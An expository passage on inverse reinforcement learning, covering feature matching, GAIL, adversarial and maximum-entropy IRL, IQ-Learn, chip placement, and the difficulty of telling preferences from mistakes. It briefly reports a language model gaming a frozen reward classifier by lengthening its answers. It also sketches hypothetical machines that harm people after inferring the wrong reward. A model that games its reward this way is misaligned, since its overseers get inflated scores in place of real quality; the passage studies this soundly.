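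Their alternative also requires the designer to say whether each feature is good or bad. It treats the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a mixture of policies and an imaginary opponent chooses non-negative weights to make the apprentice do as badly as possible relative to the expert. The apprentice can always at least tie, because for any fixed weights some policy does as well as the expert. If a mixture collects more of every good feature than the expert does, it does better than the expert under any weights the opponent could choose. The number of rounds the algorithm needs grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection method.

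With the bad expert, this apprentice drove at medium speed and never crashed or left the road. With a fast but careless expert, who had 1.1 collisions a second, it kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 a second. However, it also drove at medium speed without crashing when it had no expert to watch, so the bad expert's recordings seem to have contributed little. The improvement came from the designer's statement that collisions are bad. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both it and its negative, but Syed and Schapire point out that doing this for every feature makes the method mimic the expert again.

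### Choosing the features

The designer also has to choose the right features. Suppose a driver always keeps 30 metres from the car in front, and the only relevant feature is the average distance. A machine that spends half its time at 10 metres and half at 50 has the same feature expectations. It performs as well as the driver if every metre is worth the same to the driver, but much worse if the driver cares far more about the last few metres, and comparing feature expectations won't reveal the difference. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem in their simulator by recording distance in ten separate bands.

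They proved that performance degrades gradually when the features are incomplete, with an extra loss at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out. But a designer who doesn't know the reward can't measure that part. More recent methods learn the features from data, which makes the assumption that they are complete more plausible but doesn't remove it. For example, *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) matches learned features directly, but its guarantee still requires them to be rich enough to express the expert's reward, which a designer generally can't ensure without knowing something about that reward.

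At the other extreme, the designer could use a separate feature for every pair of state and action. Any reward is then a weighted sum of features, and matching the expert's totals exactly means reproducing the expert's policy. In a large problem, though, the recordings contain only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. A learner that matched the recorded totals exactly would have to avoid every pair that happened to be missing from the recordings.

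### A classifier in place of the list

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a method known as GAIL. It trains a neural network to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and uses the network's output as the learner's reward. Nobody has to list features by hand, because the network learns the differences from the data.

The network's output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. Training repeats three steps. First, the learner acts in the environment and records its state-action pairs. Second, the network adjusts its weights to raise D on the learner's pairs and lower it on the expert's. Third, the learner changes its policy slightly to earn more of the reward −log D(s, a), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's.

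For any learner, the best possible classifier outputs the learner's frequency for a pair divided by the sum of the learner's and the expert's frequencies. If the expert produces a pair three times as often as the learner does, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39, whereas if the learner produces it three times as often, D is 0.75 and the reward is only 0.29. Pulling the learner towards pairs it under-uses reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical.

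Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained on the true reward. They compared it with behaviour cloning and with a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching adapted to neural-network policies. The table gives average scores on three of the tasks, using the smallest set of demonstrations for each.

| Task | Recorded runs | Random | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
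|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Four-legged ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Feature matching equalled the expert on the hopper but did far worse than random movement on the ant, even with more recordings. Ho and Ermon argue that such methods fail when no weighted sum of their features explains the expert's behaviour well. GAIL, however, did worse than cloning on a simple reaching task with four recordings. It also needs a great deal of practice. The humanoid learned from roughly 4,000 recorded state-action pairs but generated 75 million of its own during training.

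Researchers still use classifiers in this way, often alongside other rewards. *ADP* (2026) trains simulated humanoids to walk, and its reward includes a classifier's score for short windows of motion. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains language models with a classifier that compares their answers with human ones, but the classifier's score counts only if an automatic checker has accepted the answer.

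### What is left of the reward

When GAIL succeeds completely, the learner produces each state-action pair as often as the expert does. The classifier then cannot distinguish them, so D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is a constant 0.69, which fits any behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call GAIL's classifier unsuitable as a reward. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) adds that the final classifier cannot train a new policy from scratch.

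The projection algorithm ends in the same way, since its weights are the gap between expert and learner, and a perfect match makes them zero. Its earlier weights may be no better a guide to what the expert wants. Suppose the commuter takes the lane and the algorithm starts from a policy of taking the highway. The first gap is (−0.225, 0.9, −0.0675), which rewards being in the lane and slightly penalizes arriving home. The best policy under this reward is to take the lane. This matches the commuter exactly, so the algorithm stops, even though the reward penalizes getting home.

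An output near 0.5 doesn't prove that the learner has succeeded, either. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a simulation of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. They then varied only the distance between peg and ball in recorded expert positions. The classifier consistently rated shorter distances as more expert-like, but its outputs ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. The learner played badly, drifting passively towards the centre. Sohm and colleagues say they can't tell whether the weak signal caused the poor play. The learner could command speeds five times the expert's limit, so the classifier may have told the two apart by speed alone.

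Freezing the classifier before training ends preserves a reward that varies, but the learner may find ways to exploit it. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fitted a classifier to eight features of a small language model's answers, including helpfulness and length. In one experiment, they froze the classifier and trained the model on its score. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532, and the classifier came to rate the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers near 648 tokens. With another language model as judge, the model trained with refitting won 85.8% of its decided comparisons with the original model, compared with 58.1% for the model trained with the frozen classifier. Freezing did almost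 no harm when length was left out of the features, so the damage depended on the learner having a feature that was easy to exploit.

### On other roads

The performance guarantee covers only the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Feature expectations depend on the roads as well as the commuter's tastes, so widening the highway makes the target outdated. A machine that kept matching the old totals of (0, 0.9, 0.81) would stay in the lane, just as a cloned policy would.

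Fu and colleagues tried to keep GAIL's method of training while recovering a reward that would survive such changes. They built the learner's own action probabilities into the classifier:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

Here D is the probability that the expert produced the move. When the learner matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, f equals log π(a | s), so it still contains information about the expert. The method splits f into a reward g(s) that depends only on the state and a shaping bonus, γh(s′) − h(s), that can account for the rest of f. This split is meant to stop f from being merely the expert's policy in another form.

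Fu and colleagues tested this in a maze where a wall moved between training and testing. Only the version with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while the others tried to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked. In the test with the disabled ant, the state-only version scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy GAIL had learned on the healthy ant and 316 for an ant trained on the true reward. On standard tasks where nothing changed, GAIL and the unrestricted version of their method performed about equally well.

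## Treating the expert as noisily rational

A commuter who prefers the lane will still take the highway on some evenings, out of habit or because they misjudge the traffic. Ng and Russell's condition doesn't allow for this. If a perfectly rational commuter takes the lane twice and the highway once from the same junction, the two roads must have exactly equal value. With the other scores from the earlier example, that means a jam scores exactly −7. If the commuter also varies their route at other junctions, this adds more exact ties, and soon the only rewards that satisfy them all make every choice equally good, so a machine can't use them to choose between routes.

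The remedy is to give every action, including mistakes, a nonzero probability under each candidate reward. An action that looks like a mistake under one reward then makes that reward less probable without ruling it out.

### Boltzmann rationality

Most of the literature assumes *Boltzmann rationality*. In state s, the person picks action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

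where Q is the value of an action under the reward parameters θ and the sum runs over all the available actions. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they become certain to choose the best action.

Suppose someone can move left or right and has one of two goals. Under goal 1, moving left is worth 2 and moving right is worth 0. Under goal 2, the values are reversed. If β = 1, a person with goal 1 moves left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a person with goal 2 moves left with probability 0.12. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one left move should give goal 1 a probability of 0.88. Each further left move multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, so three left moves raise the probability to 0.998. If the third move is to the right instead, it cancels one of the left moves and the probability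 returns to 0.88. With β = 0.1, one left move raises the probability only to 0.55, and it takes ten left moves to reach 0.88.

Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same.

The earlier assumption in the driverless car example, that people take their preferred road nine times in ten, implies that trivial mistakes are as common as disastrous ones. Under Boltzmann rationality, worse mistakes are rarer. With β = 1, a commuter takes the lane on 50.6% of trips if a jam scores −7.1, on 55.6% if it scores −8 and on practically all of them if it scores −700. But the formula describes random slips, so it fits badly if someone makes the same mistake every time.

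### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir built Bayesian IRL on this formula. For each candidate reward, they multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions, then multiply the result by the reward's prior probability. This treats each action as separate evidence, which requires the expert's policy to stay fixed. The expert must also be trying to collect reward, not exploring to find out where it is.

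The prior can express what the observer knows about the task. If most states probably have little or no reward, a Laplace prior is suitable because it peaks sharply at zero. For a task with a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours very high and very low rewards over middling ones. They also prove that, given the complete policy of an optimal expert, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Favouring simple rewards, as that algorithm does, is therefore equivalent to assuming that few states have significant rewards.

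Ramachandran and Amir advise against using the single most probable reward, because the distribution over rewards typically has several peaks. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the reward, so a policy's average value over the distribution equals its value under the average reward. A machine that will learn nothing more about the reward can therefore plan with the average. The driverless car did this when it gave the highway an average reward of 7.65. A machine that can ask questions needs the full distribution, because the average doesn't show how uncertain the reward is.

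The distribution over rewards is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the space of rewards, designed to visit each region in proportion to its probability. Each proposed step requires the Q-values for a new reward, which normally means solving a new planning problem. PolicyWalk saves computation by keeping the current best policy and revising it only when the new reward makes another action better. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and nearly optimal demonstrators, it recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies.

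Even so, Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reverses the calculation by sampling Q-values and computing the reward from them, which takes much less computation. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous states.

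### Maximum entropy over whole routes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that applying the Boltzmann formula one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One has its own road out of A, while the other two share a road and divide later. A driver who applies the formula at each fork is equally likely to take either branch, so the first route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. In some road networks, the best route isn't the most probable one.

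Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole routes instead. They start from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the expert's feature totals, which leaves a choice, because many different distributions over routes have the same totals. To choose among them, they use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Picking the distribution with the highest entropy avoids favouring any route for reasons that the totals don't support. When every action has a certain outcome, the result is

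P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a route, f_ζ is the list of its feature totals, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, so each of the three routes from A to B now has probability one third. An extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the recorded routes. The gradient, which says how to adjust the weights, is the expert's average feature counts minus the counts the model expects:

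∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

For example, suppose two routes differ only in that one includes a left turn, and drivers take the route with the turn 20% of the time. With a weight of zero on left turns, the model predicts an average of 0.5 left turns per trip. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight falls until it reaches −1.39, where the model predicts an average of 0.2.

At that point the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. Unlike their projection algorithm, this method still has a reward when the match is perfect, because it uses the gap between expert and learner only to adjust the reward weights.

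Counting whole routes also has a drawback, because the model predicts more traffic on a road if the map lists it as two nearly identical roads, even though the driver's options have hardly changed.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. Twenty-two features described each route by its turns and by the miles it covered on roads of each type, speed and width. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to fit one set of weights for all the drivers, then tested it on the other 7,403.

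Each method received a trip's start and destination and had to predict the route.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

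Maximum-margin planning looks for a reward under which the expert's routes score higher than all others by a margin. The maximum entropy method beat every alternative by a statistically significant amount, but its lead over the Boltzmann methods was small. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already matched most of the distance they drove. The test measured only how well each method predicted routes, and couldn't show whether the weights were right because nobody knew the drivers' true preferences.

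The model can also predict where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, a destination becomes less likely if the route so far would be a poor way to reach it, so a taxi heading west is probably not going to the east of the city. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 study at Google Maps that applied IRL to far more driving data. It fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of IRL.

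### When outcomes depend on luck

Ziebart and colleagues treated the outcome of each turn in Pittsburgh as certain. For uncertain outcomes, they proposed multiplying each route's weight by the probability of the chance events along it, assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. This method can go wrong when chance has a larger effect, as in the commuter's choice.

For the commuter who scores a jam at −8, a clear run on the highway is worth 9, a jammed run 0.9 and the lane 7.2. The highway's total weight is 0.75e⁹ + 0.25e^0.9, or about 6,078, and the lane's is e^7.2, or about 1,339. The model predicts that the commuter takes the highway 82% of the time, even though the lane is better on average. Making the jam worse barely changes this, because the jammed run already contributes almost nothing to the total. Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula treats good luck as something the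 driver can choose, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. For a 75% chance of a clear road, the penalty is only 0.29.

This can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose the commuter takes the lane on 55.6% of trips. However much the commuter dislikes jams, the formula gives the lane at most 18% of trips if the other scores stay the same. The observer could fit the data by raising the lane's score from −1 to about 0.9, and would conclude that the commuter enjoys the lane. A machine with that reward would keep taking the lane after the highway was widened, even though the commuter would switch.

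Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the problem. The entropy of a whole run is the sum of two parts, one from the person's choices and one from chance events. They maximise only the first part, which they call causal entropy because each choice can depend only on what has happened so far. The solution is a softened version of Bellman's equation:

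Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first line averages over chance outcomes before exponentiating, so the commuter takes the highway 44% of the time, as Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts. The second line replaces the best action's value with a "soft maximum" that is higher when there are more good options. In the three-route example, the shared road is worth log 2 more than the other road because it leads to two routes, so it gets two thirds of the traffic and each route still gets a third. The gradient is again the expert's feature counts minus the expected feature counts. The two methods agree whenever outcomes are certain.

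One of their tests used five short attempts at hovering a simulated helicopter, made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. Maximum-margin planning produced a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. With causal entropy, the researchers learned a cost function and computed the best controller for it. In problems of this type, with quadratic costs, such a controller is always at least as good as the demonstrations and often better, because it can leave out the demonstrator's random errors.

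### The same formula in economics

Economists had reached nearly the same model by another path. In the dynamic discrete choice models that John Rust developed in the 1980s, people never make mistakes. Each action has an extra reward, or "shock", that the person can see but the economist can't. The commuter might take the highway one evening because a friend needs a lift. If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the probability of each action is

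π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

where σ measures the spread of the shocks. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. Rawat and Rust show that the Q-values are also the soft ones from causal entropy IRL. The reason is that people tend to choose an action when its shock is favourable. On average, the shock of a chosen action is −σ log π(a | s), and averaging this over the actions gives σ times the entropy. What one literature treats as a bonus for randomness is, in the other, the average benefit of reasons the observer can't see.

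Bayesian IRL differs slightly from both because it uses ordinary Q-values. Its modeled expert can make errors at any step but evaluates each action as though all later actions will be optimal.

The two interpretations fit the same data but have different implications for a machine meant to help the commuter. With β = 1 and a jam at −8, a commuter whose highway trips are mistakes averages 7.10, and a machine that always takes the lane raises this to 7.20. If the commuter has good reasons for those trips, the average including the hidden rewards is 7.79, and the same machine lowers it to 7.20. The loss in the second case is several times the gain in the first, and the machine can't tell from records of the commuter's choices which case applies.

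Fitting these models normally means solving a planning problem for every reward the algorithm tries. In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this by first estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the remaining equations have to be solved only once.

### Neural networks as reward functions

The maximum entropy gradient extends to rewards that are not weighted sums of features. Gleave and Toyer show that the reward function's gradient can replace the feature counts, so a neural network can represent the reward and nobody has to list the features. The original argument from feature matching no longer applies, but they report that the method still works well in practice. Solving the soft Bellman equation at every gradient step is a bigger obstacle, because it requires known transition probabilities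 and few enough states to list.

*Guided cost learning*, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates the expectation in the gradient from practice runs. As Rawat and Rust describe it, a policy generates runs in the environment, and the algorithm gives more weight to runs that the current reward makes likely but the policy seldom produces. It then adjusts the reward and improves the policy for a few steps, without first finding the best policy. The method extended maximum entropy IRL to continuous control problems with many variables.

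Adversarial IRL, the method Fu and colleagues tested on the disabled ant, trains a classifier whose output contains a function f that splits into a reward g and a shaping bonus. The soft Bellman equation explains why this split can work. If outcomes are certain and the reward depends only on the state, then

log π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

When the learner matches the expert, f equals the left-hand side of the equation. The form assumed for f, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), has the same structure as the right-hand side. Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward and h the value, each up to a constant. If outcomes are random, the equation contains the average value over possible next states, but h is evaluated only at the state that occurred, so g and h match the reward and value only approximately. If the reward also depends on the action, changes in h can offset changes in g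 and leave f the same.

Extra assumptions can restore the split. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people reading serialised fiction. Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. This fixed the value of quitting and let them infer the reward for reading on.

*IQ-Learn*, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids training a separate reward and policy against each other. It trains one network to represent Q. The policy follows from the Boltzmann formula, and the reward comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

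r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For example, taking the lane from the junction is worth 7.2 and being in the lane is worth 8. Subtracting 0.9 × 8 from 7.2 leaves 0, the junction's own score.

The ambiguity that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch identified remains after this rearrangement. One number per state is still free, so IQ-Learn uses a penalty to choose among the possibilities. Rawat and Rust also cite a proof that the method does not determine Q in states the expert never reached.

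| Method | What it needs | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | A prior, a value for β and a model of the environment | A distribution over rewards |
| Causal entropy IRL | Features and a model of the environment | One set of reward weights and a policy |
| Guided cost learning | Practice in the environment | A neural-network reward and a policy |
| Adversarial IRL | Practice, plus certain outcomes and a state-only reward for its guarantee | The reward up to a constant, and a policy |
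| IQ-Learn | Recorded moves and a penalty on the reward | Q-values, a policy and one reward that fits them |

### Learning from chip layouts

Chip design is a recent use of IQ-Learn. Engineers position large components, such as memory blocks, before placing smaller ones and routing the wires between them. Reinforcement learning systems for this task are mostly rewarded for keeping wires short, but experts also consider things that are hard to express as a formula, such as awkward gaps. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead used IQ-Learn to infer a reward from finished layouts.

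For each of two benchmark collections, they used 50 layouts of a single chip design that an expert helped make. A finished layout doesn't record the order of the decisions, so they assumed an order and treated each component's position as one action. Placing a component has a deterministic outcome, so they could compute the reward from Q without estimating transition probabilities. They then trained a placement policy on that reward.

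On seven designs that the reward model had not seen, all from one collection, the resulting layouts used 9.16% less wire on average than those of MaskPlace, a system with the same network architecture but a reward based on estimated wire length. They also had 80% less congestion and 21% fewer signal paths that missed their timing targets. For the worst timing failure, however, the new method ranked third on average among the five methods tested. On the design used for training, it needed 12% more wire than the expert's layout.

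Chen and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons that ranked the expert's position for a component above a random one. They tested how often each model gave the expert's position the highest reward among a set of alternatives. On the training design, the comparison model was right every time and the IQ-Learn model 78% of the time. On a very different design, the comparison model's accuracy fell to 9%, no better than a random model's, and the IQ-Learn model's fell to 38%.

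## Telling preferences apart from mistakes

People's actions depend on what they want, what they believe and how they make decisions, but an observer sees only the actions. The methods described so far assume that the person knows how the world works and chooses well, apart from random slips. Real mistakes, however, are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine that didn't know that people underestimate how long their work will take might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. If it instead attributed the behavior to a weakness for short-term pleasure, it might conclude that the student enjoys the late nights, and delete the draft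 so that the student could write it again.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an imaginary character, Alice, who takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. So she either walked further than necessary for doughnuts or never reached the café she wanted.

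Hyperbolic discounting could explain her route. It divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Unlike the discount factor γ, this can make people change their minds as a reward gets close. Suppose k is 1. The doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −5 one step later, when Alice regrets it, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 6 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 8 in total and the doughnut 3. At the start, the shop is six steps away and the café eight, so the doughnut is worth 8/7 − 5/8 = 0.52 and the café 2/9 + 6/10 = 0.82, and Alice heads for the café. When she is one step from the shop and three from the café, the doughnut is worth 8/2 − 5/3 = 2.33 and the café 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.70, so she goes into the shop.

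Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A *sophisticated* planner with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid passing the shop. Other assumptions about Alice give other preferences:

| Assumption about Alice | Inferred preference |
|---|---|
| She is naive about temptation | The café, but not by much |
| She didn't know the nearer branch was open | Doughnuts |
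| She knew about both branches and planned well | The further branch over the nearer one |
| Her choices are very noisy | Hardly anything |

In another test, Alice ate at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. The 50 people who saw the same three walks were almost evenly divided, with 54% (±7 points) saying she prefers the café. Their answers can't show whether the model was right, because Alice is imaginary and has no true preference.

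### Any behaviour fits any reward

Evans and colleagues supplied their model with a short list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such a list. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and errors. The observed policy is π = p(R).

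They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. Watching for longer would therefore add nothing. The remaining task is to work out which pair produced the policy, and every reward function is still a candidate. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Three pairs are especially simple:

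- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a perfectly anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, with the same reward negated
- an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere

A sensible explanation can also be negated and still fit the same behavior. Suppose the commuter scores a jam at 8, the lane at 1 and arriving home at −10, the negatives of the earlier scores. The highway is worth −6.975 and the lane −7.2, so a commuter who always picks the worse road takes the lane, just as before. A machine that acted on this explanation would send the commuter down the highway and, if it could, keep them from ever getting home.

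Watching a perfectly rational expert on other road networks can remove much of the ambiguity. That doesn't help here, because the anti-rational commuter behaves just like the rational one on every network. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that the possible harm is large. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst loss possible under any policy and any reward.

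### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
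2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs listed above, so these are all close to the minimum.
3. A few lines are also enough to negate both halves of a pair, so the intended explanation is about as simple as its opposite.
4. The intended explanation, which matches human judgement about what counts as a mistake, needs far more information than the policy alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 1 to 3 for any programming language in which these operations are short. They only argue for step 4, and call it a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong each bias is in each setting, and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument.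 Nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from errors, despite a very long search.

Simplicity couldn't pick out the intended explanation even if that explanation were as simple as its rivals, so the problem doesn't depend entirely on step 4. If step 4 is true, the problem is worse, because simplicity then favours the wrong answers.

But step 3 has a gap. "About as simple" means the two program lengths differ by at most a modest constant, and the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. A ten-bit difference would make one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as the other. Simplicity might therefore favour the commuter's true reward over its negation, but the argument gives no reason to expect that it does.

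Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent planner among the simplest. Limiting only the complexity of the reward also favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero. Limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the perfectly rational and anti-rational planners.

### Unlimited data and computing power

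Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came to a similar view in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this version of the problem far from solved.

Christiano's reason is that machine learning researchers normally judge a model by its accuracy, and a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's behaviour, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine needs a way to identify which parts of that behaviour to discard, and making the model more accurate doesn't provide one. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human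 behaviour.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because the table already contains their answers. Someone still has to assume the answers are roughly true, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people are approximately rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. His argument is also weaker if a machine only needs to match an expert, since it can then copy the expert's behavior, mistakes included.

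### Assuming that people are mostly right

The observer can narrow the possibilities by assuming that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent planners, but not a perfect planner paired with a reward for doing exactly what the person does. To exclude that pair, the observer also has to restrict the reward, for example by making it depend only on where someone is and not on the action they take.

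Shah and colleagues made both assumptions and tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases from many tasks. They trained a neural network planner that took a map and a reward as input and produced a policy. The demonstrators were simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a version that made random slips. Each walker used the same planner on every grid, which is a strong assumption for real people, who may have different biases in different tasks.

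Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over all the walkers.

| How the network learned to plan | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| From simulated optimal walkers | 67.0% |
| From simulated Boltzmann-rational walkers | 79.7% |
| From 7,000 of the demonstrations, with their true rewards given | 89.5% |
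| From optimal walkers, then adjusted to fit the demonstrations | 86.4% |
| From the demonstrations alone | 2.6% |

Learning the biases therefore helped, but only when the network had true rewards or a competent planner to start from. The network that learned from the demonstrations alone predicted behaviour best. On new grids it predicted 72.4% of the optimal walker's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. This is a small example of Christiano's point, since the most accurate model of the walkers' behaviour was almost useless for finding out what they wanted.

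The network also planned imperfectly, and this often lowered the machine's reward by more than learning the biases raised it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with a nearly exact planning calculation that assumed no bias, the machine earned 98.1% of the maximum reward from the optimal walker's demonstrations, compared with 86.9% for the network given true rewards. This calculation also did better with every biased walker that made no random slips, but with some of the walkers that did slip, it earned less than 10% of the maximum.

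### Other ways to supply the missing assumption

The method that earned 89.5% needed someone to state the true reward in 7,000 tasks. That is easy in a simulation, where the experimenters choose the rewards. With real people, stating the true reward requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a claim about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone can't provide. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. If researchers could identify the shared assumptions, they could build them into a machine.

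A machine might also look at how someone reaches a decision. Suppose a poker player calls a bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite rewards lead to the same action. An observer who could follow her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on her opponent's manner, but would first have to know what the signals in her brain represent, which also requires assumptions.

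Another proposal is to treat mistakes as the result of making the best use of limited time and thought. A chess player who overlooks a trap ten moves ahead may be planning as well as anyone could in the time available. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might explain many biases, but they think the approach would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. A simpler version limits only how many steps ahead the person is assumed to look. This is easy to compute, but the observer still has to choose the limit.

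### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

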